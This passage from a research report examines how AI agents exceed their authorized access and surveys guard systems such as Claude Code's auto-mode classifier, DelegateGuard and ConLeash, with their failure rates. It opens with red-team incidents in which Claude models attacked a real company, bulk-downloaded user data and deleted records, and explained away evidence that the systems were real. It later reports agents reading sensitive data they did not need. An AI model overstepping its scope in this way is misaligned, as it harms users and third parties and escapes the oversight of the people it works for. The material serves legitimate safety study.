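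Anthropic first said the models had wrongly believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. During the investigation, Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

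Claude Opus 4.7 is a clear example of an agent inferring authority from access. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption, and it went on to download user data in bulk and delete records, so it overstepped in both what it read and what it changed. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points partway through the incident and added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

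That result shows more than the paired test by Qu and colleagues about how an agent interprets the lack of a stated scope, because Opus 4.7 wrote down its inference. It treated being able to reach the company as a reason to think it was allowed to, and evidence against that conclusion often changed what it did. However, this all comes from four runs of one exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 responded differently to new evidence. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Stating the scope more clearly may not help much with a model that explains away evidence.

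These incidents are hard to turn into a rate. The first review found that six of 141,006 runs had reached real organizations' systems, but most of the other runs probably gave the model no comparable reason to look beyond the exercise. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside its stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody orders the model to attack and safeguards such as Claude Code's approval classifier are running.

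### Reading more than the task needs

None of these studies gives a separate rate for unauthorized reading. Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer, but they measure whether an agent needed to read something, a stricter test than whether it was allowed to.

The larger study is PrivacyPeek, by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AuthorizationBench. It tested ten models on 1,182 made-up tasks that an agent could complete without reading certain sensitive items. The share of tasks in which a model read at least one such item ranged from 6.77% to 51.95%. A small Llama model had the lowest rate but failed almost half the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest. In general, the models that completed more tasks also read more that they didn't need. But GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of the tasks and read unneeded sensitive items in only 20.56%, so an agent can do the work well while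 over-reading much less often than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

PrivacyPeek covers seven kinds of unneeded reading, some much worse than others. An agent might request a patient's whole record when the task needs two laboratory results, or load years of measurements when the user asked about today. It might open an unrelated staff list or a file with "do not read" in its name, or collect purchase records from which it could infer that someone is pregnant. Maya would probably forgive an agent that loaded an old reminder along with the new one. Opening the solicitor's letters is more like opening the "do not read" file, even though the letters aren't marked.

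*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) examined where an agent looks when it has a choice. Each of the 55 tasks requires one missing fact, such as the terminal where a passenger needs to be picked up. For that task, the agent can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details. All three sources give the same answer, and the agent sees a description of each before choosing. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) opened the private account in 30% of the runs in which they found the fact and completed the task. The rate rose to 45% when the user couldn't reply, even though the public page was still available. Making the request urgent had no detectable effect.

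A general instruction to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source lowered the rate by only about one percentage point. Labels that rated each source's intrusiveness lowered it by seven points, and the instruction and labels together lowered it by 15. The instruction may have done so little by itself because it left the models to judge which sources were intrusive. If so, a general instruction to respect Maya's privacy may not stop an agent from opening her letters unless something also tells it that they are private.

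Both benchmarks probably overstate unauthorized reading. A user who has connected her travel account may be happy for the agent to look up a terminal there, and might find being asked more annoying. The agent didn't need to open the account, but it may well have had the authority to. Neither benchmark distinguishes such reading from reading she would object to.

Other privacy tests measure what agents pass on. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that agents put an average of 5.88 items of sensitive personal data into each call to an outside tool, of which about 3.7 were unnecessary. Maya's agent could similarly share too much when it writes to the dental practice. But an agent could read every letter from her solicitor and still get a perfect score on these tests if it never passed on their contents.

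Direct evidence about what agents read comes from a few artificial tasks, mostly run on models that newer ones have overtaken. The most recent models in PrivacyPeek are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither benchmark used real mailboxes or included users' views on what they would have minded. Wijesekera and colleagues did collect such views from phone users, who said they would have blocked about a third of the accesses they reviewed. A similar study of agents could show people the messages their agent had opened during a week and ask which ones they would have kept closed.

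Without such a list, people are unlikely to notice the problem. Someone may eventually notice that a file is gone, but a letter looks the same after an agent has read it. This probably affects even AuthorizationBench, because its 44 original cases came from public sources, and people can only report what they have noticed. Emily saw that messages had moved, which is how she found out that her agent had overstepped, and she would have had nothing to report if it had only read them.

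## Rules for keeping an agent's use of access within its purpose

Maya's token won't stop her agent from opening the solicitor's letters, and the benchmarks suggest that the model's own judgment won't always stop it either. Developers have therefore built software that checks each action against other evidence of what the user wants. That evidence can be the user's words, the user's past decisions, a purpose someone wrote down in advance, or limits the user chooses when prompted.

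### Explicit authorization

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a user authorizes what she asks for, and anything the agent chooses for itself is "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". For example, a user who types "clean up my branches" hasn't authorized the agent to delete a batch of them, and one who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't yet told it to fix anything.

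Claude Code lets the agent take some actions without a check by the classifier. The agent can use a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks most other actions, including web requests, most commands and calls to outside services. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful. A slower second pass then checks whether a flagged action matches one of more than twenty kinds of danger, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorized it.

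Anthropic adapted several examples from its log of past incidents to show what the classifier should block. In one, an agent hits a login error and starts searching settings files for other credentials. It has access to them, but somebody may have put them there for a different task. In another, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, even though that job might belong to a colleague. After a block, the agent is told the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

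Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what an approval covered. It took one user's request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, to cover a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. It also treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle requires stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, and "clean up" is weak evidence that someone wants an irreversible change. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose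 benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It based part of its case on the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Those figures imply that neither auto mode nor the tester blocked the other 110. The testers were also a low standard for comparison, and Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

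Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users and their work. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of including a block.

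The rule correctly excludes reading Maya's legal correspondence, because she authorized the agent to find an appointment and it would be reading the letters on its own initiative. The software is less suited to enforcing this. If she had saved the solicitor's letters in the folder where a coding agent was working, the agent could read them all unchecked, because file reads bypass the classifier. Her mail would come through an outside service, so the classifier would check those calls. But it doesn't receive search results, so a call to open message 4127 may look the same whether the dentist or the solicitor sent it. Anthropic has since added rules about who may access and share confidential information, but these will help only where the classifier can tell that a message is confidential.

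### Predicted approval

An agent could instead learn what Maya usually allows. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built software that predicts how a user would answer a permission request, so that she doesn't have to. This project is separate from Wu and Wermke's survey of coding-agent users.

They began with a study of 205 people in the United States, who imagined that they were training a personal assistant. Each participant saw requests such as finding last year's tax details, along with the tool and data the assistant would use. For each item of data, participants could share it always, share it this once, refuse this once or refuse always. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

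Participants' answers depended heavily on the subject. On average they chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. Even within travel tasks, they chose it 43.9% of the time for calendar data but 17.8% of the time for files from a cloud drive, because the drive held documents such as passport scans. Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people who used AI more chose it more often. When the assistant mistakenly requested unneeded data, the proportion of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79%.

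Each participant's decisions were fairly consistent within a subject, and many participants made similar decisions, which makes prediction possible. Wu and colleagues gave a language model a participant's earlier decisions and a short profile covering age, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. They also gave it recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. The model predicted whether the participant would allow or refuse each new item and gave a confidence level for each prediction.

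Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the items that participants would never share, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they would always share. When it answered only with high confidence, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

These results look less impressive given that software that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were approvals. With no record of a participant's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, and it did better than approving everything only once it had a few answers to learn from. The test also left out every "this once" answer. Those are probably the cases in which people cared most about the circumstances, and they matter most for Maya.

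Another worry is that a predictor trained on users' sharing decisions will reproduce their habit of saying yes along with their real preferences. Participants agreed to share an item 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged that the task didn't need it, and 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that it did.

Suppose the predictor uses Maya's permission record to predict whether she would let the agent open the letter that may show a court date clashing with her new dental appointment. In the invented figures used earlier, there was a 30% chance that she would object. If the predictor's error rates hold for her, a predicted yes lowers that chance to about 7%. Opening the letter without asking would then be worth about £14 to her, compared with about £27 for asking first. If she has asked only for the date of her appointment, the chance that she objects starts at 90% and is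 still 62% after a predicted yes. Even a prediction that is usually right can't justify opening the letter when her request gives so little reason to.

Even a correct prediction supplies only hypothetical consent. Maya arguably gave actual consent when she switched the assistant on, since she accepted that it would sometimes guess wrong. That argument is good for the kinds of data she saw while training it but poor for divorce letters that hadn't arrived yet, particularly as the predictor did worst on sensitive items about which people disagree. It was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it denied access to data that participants would have shared.

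### Declared purpose

A purpose can also become part of the permission itself. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe software for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Before the work starts, it records a grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨holder, purpose, labels, operations, sinks, depth, revoked⟩.

The holder is the agent that may use the grant. Labels mark kinds of data, such as confidential contract clauses. Operations are what the agent may do with the data, and sinks are the places it may send it. Depth is how many more times agents may pass the grant on, and the last part records whether somebody has canceled it. The software allows an action only if the holder proposes it for a purpose within the declared one, and the grant lists all the action's labels, its operation and its sink.

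In the main example, a user asks for a summary of a contract, and the first agent passes the formatting to a second. The second agent's grant can be narrower than the first's but never wider, and here it allows only formatting the text and returning it to the user. If a clause hidden in the contract tells the second agent to send the text to an outside address, DelegateGuard refuses because the grant doesn't allow sending text there. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from the original also stops working, which matters because the second agent may start its part after the cancellation. In five tests of this situation, DelegateGuard always stopped the second agent from sending its data, while a simple list of approved destinations never did. The prototype's grants have no expiry dates, however, so they stay in force unless someone cancels them.

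For Maya's question, the grant might name the mail agent as holder, "find dental appointment" as the purpose, mail from the practice as the only label, reading as the only operation, and a reply to her as the only sink. This would keep the agent from reading the solicitor's letters, but only if the messages were already labeled correctly. Tran-Truong and colleagues leave the labeling to the connector, the software that links the agent to the mailbox. If the connector labels all her mail "private email", the grant has to allow both the dentist's messages and the solicitor's letters, or neither. DelegateGuard relies on templates, company rules and the user's confirmation to turn a task into a grant, which it then enforces. It doesn't infer what the user means from her request.

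In tests with a small open model, 38 of 45 workflows containing planted instructions leaked data without the software, compared with nine when it was used. Those nine leaks all came from code review, where the agent's legitimate job was to post a comment that outsiders could see. All 45 ordinary workflows still finished with the software in use.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this kind could have prevented such leaks. Their proof covers any monitor whose decisions depend on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and history of a grant, but not on the content or amount of data. If such a monitor allows an agent to send a harmless message to a sink that outsiders can observe, it must also allow a secret in place of that message when everything else is the same, because its inputs are identical. For example, if Maya lets the agent tell the dental practice when she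 is busy, the monitor can't distinguish "Maya is busy on Tuesday" from "Maya is in the divorce court on Tuesday" when both carry calendar data to the practice.

Software that reads outgoing messages can tell these apart, but the version they tried blocked anything that contained the secret. This stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks in which the agent was supposed to pass the secret to the user or to an internal record. They conclude that a system needs both limits on authority and some control over content.

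The proof concerns sending, but the same reasoning applies to reading. If the dental reminder and the solicitor's letters carry the same label, a monitor that checks only labels has to treat them alike. The tests would not have revealed this problem. When Tran-Truong and colleagues deliberately gave agents one extra outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. None succeeded when they gave agents extra labels instead, because an attack counted as successful only if data went somewhere it shouldn't or an agent gained or kept authority it shouldn't have. With an extra label, Maya's agent could still read her divorce correspondence.

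### Matching a task to its permissions

DelegateGuard needs someone to translate a request into a grant. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) tried to automate a similar step in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*. In their design, a trusted intermediary passes the user's original request to the server that issues tokens. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model compares the tool's description with the request, and the server issues a token only if the two match.

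El Helou and colleagues tested this on tasks they had generated from 352 tools, pairing each task with tools it needed and tools it didn't. The model judged 96% of the pairs correctly for tasks that needed one tool. This fell to 86% for two tools and 72% for three, mostly because the model refused needed tools. On the three-tool tasks, it approved only 57% of the needed tools. When the researchers combined the decisions for each task, the rate of wrongful refusal reached 78%. The model refused far less often on another set of tasks, where requests tended to spell out each step. People rarely write to an assistant that way, since much of an assistant's appeal is not having to plan the steps.

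Even a perfect matcher of this kind wouldn't protect the letters. For the task of finding an appointment, it would grant permission to search and read mail but not send it, and the resulting token would let the agent read every message Maya has. The system in *Beyond OAuth*, which permits only the calls a task implies, is more precise and leaves no permission behind afterwards. But it works best when the request already determines those calls, as when a user asks to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another account, and Maya's request doesn't determine which calls the agent will need.

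The software that records a purpose can also fail to pass it on to the service that holds the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service can check that permission correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Gmail's scopes can't express Maya's purpose either, so any software that limits the agent to dental mail has to sit between the agent and Gmail. The agent must not be able to reach Gmail any other way.

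### Consent refined in steps

Maya could also set the limits herself as the need arises. ConLeash, a system by Li and colleagues, treats the scope a user picks from several options in a prompt as evidence of her intent.

ConLeash intercepts each tool call, and a language model describes it by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (reading, writing, deleting or running code). An earlier permission covers a new call only if it covers all four parts. For example, permission to read a folder covers reading a file in it, but not deleting that file or reading one elsewhere. If the call is covered, it goes ahead without a prompt. Otherwise ConLeash offers the user permissions of different widths, such as this file, this folder or the whole project, and the user's choice becomes a rule for later calls.

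Users can widen their permissions by choosing a broader option at the next prompt. To narrow them, they can write a prohibition in plain language, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients". ConLeash converts this into a fixed rule that no later approval can override. When two ordinary rules overlap, the more specific one applies, and if the closest rules conflict, ConLeash prompts the user again.

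ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps on a benchmark of 984 sequences of tool calls. But Li and colleagues worked out the right answers by simulating the system's own decision procedure, so the score mostly measures how reliably the language model translates calls into the four-part description. It doesn't show that the boundaries are where users would want them.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Among the 1,435 tool calls, they counted 291 that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary local file operation, whereas ConLeash flagged it because the user's consent had covered only the first project. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison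 doesn't show that auto mode is bad at identifying dangerous or unrequested actions, which is its purpose. An action that goes beyond an earlier permission may be neither, since the user may have asked for it in her latest message.

Catching 278 crossings also requires asking the user about most of them, or five to six questions per session. Li and colleagues don't report how many needless questions ConLeash would have added. In their trial with 16 people, it reused earlier permissions for 41.9% of tool calls, and 15 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. But each new call took nearly five seconds to translate. Participants in a one-hour study of permissions also probably read the options more carefully than they would after dozens of sessions at work.

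The trial participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of them. It couldn't interpret the other three, such as "don't touch my photos", because they were too vague. "Leave my solicitor's letters alone" is vague in the same way. A person would understand it at once, but the software needs a list of the addresses the solicitor writes from and a rule for whether a letter that Maya forwarded to her sister counts.

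Adapted to mail, ConLeash could handle the dental question well. When the agent first tried to open the practice's reminder, the prompt could offer access to that message, all messages from the practice, or the whole mailbox. Maya would pick the practice, and any attempt to open the solicitor's letters would trigger a new prompt. The following week, she asks what the solicitor wants her to sign and chooses "always allow" for the solicitor's messages. That choice is sensible and fairly narrow, but ConLeash records what the agent may open without recording the purpose, and its rules can't include a time limit. The next time Maya asks about the dentist, the agent can open the solicitor's letters without a prompt.

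### How their errors compare

The systems' error rates come from different tests, so the table can't rank them. It does show what each tends to get wrong.

| System | Needless refusals | Unwanted access | Questions for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 overeager actions | Few, because the agent first looks for another route |
| Wu and colleagues' predictor | 14.8% of data that people would always share | 15.2% of data that people would never share | None, or 74.1% of requests if it decides only when confident |
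| DelegateGuard | None in 45 ordinary workflows | Leaks in 9 of 45 attacked workflows | Confirmation of new outside destinations, unless a company rule covers them |
| El Helou and colleagues' matcher | 43% of needed tools in three-tool tasks | About a fifth of the tools it approved in those tasks | Not tested |
| ConLeash | Rare, since it usually asks instead | 4.5% of boundary crossings in real sessions | Five or six per session, plus any needless ones |

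A needless refusal does the least harm when the agent can recover from it. After auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, so a developer can use a strict rule. El Helou and colleagues' matcher could leave an agent without a tool it can't replace, and the user would soon look for a way to switch the matcher off. But nobody can undo unwanted reading, so for private mail it's worth accepting more refusals to prevent it, provided the agent says what it left unopened.

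Users who stop reading an agent's extra questions can grant access they didn't want to give. This is the main risk for ConLeash, and for a predictor that passes three quarters of its decisions back to the user. ConLeash has some protection, because clicking a narrow option out of habit grants less access than clicking "always allow". The order of the options may therefore matter a good deal, since many people would probably choose "whole mailbox" if it came first.

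None of these systems corrects a purpose that someone states too broadly. If Maya tells the agent to "sort out my mail", auto mode's classifier has to infer what that covers, and a template for DelegateGuard might reasonably include every label she has. She could make the same mistake in ConLeash by choosing the widest option. The predictor doesn't use a stated purpose, but a few careless uses of "always share" would have a similar effect. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to someone who delegated it, and to contest it afterwards. Written limits help with this because Maya can look at a grant that lists "all mail" and see what went wrong. She would find it much harder to contest a prediction based on other people's answers.

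A system that combined these rules would have to decide when each applies. Zhou and Zhang usefully distinguish making a choice within a grant from expanding the grant. In their example, a user authorizes the agent to send a report to a partner organization's contact, and a trusted directory lists Alice as that contact. The agent can use the directory to identify the recipient, but it can't add Bob just because a document says to copy him in. Similarly, the agent can use search results and past habits to work out which of several messages is Maya's dental reminder. Those sources can't extend her request about the dentist to reading legal letters, which she would have to authorize explicitly.

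This also limits how an agent should use predictions. It could sensibly use them to rank the messages that Maya's request already covers, or to decide which question is worth interrupting her for, but it shouldn't use them to expand the request on her behalf.

Zhou and Zhang also suggest authorizing exploration separately from the task itself, since an agent often needs less access to choose a plan than to carry it out. The agent could begin with senders, dates and subject lines, pick the likeliest message, and only then get permission to open it. If several plans would work, it should prefer one that fits the existing grant and exposes less, such as checking Maya's calendar before her mail. Gmail's headers-and-labels scope would be enough for exploration, but other software would then have to hold the full token and give the agent only the dental reminder. Even then, a subject line like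 "Your divorce hearing on 14 May" would reveal something Maya might have preferred to keep from the agent.
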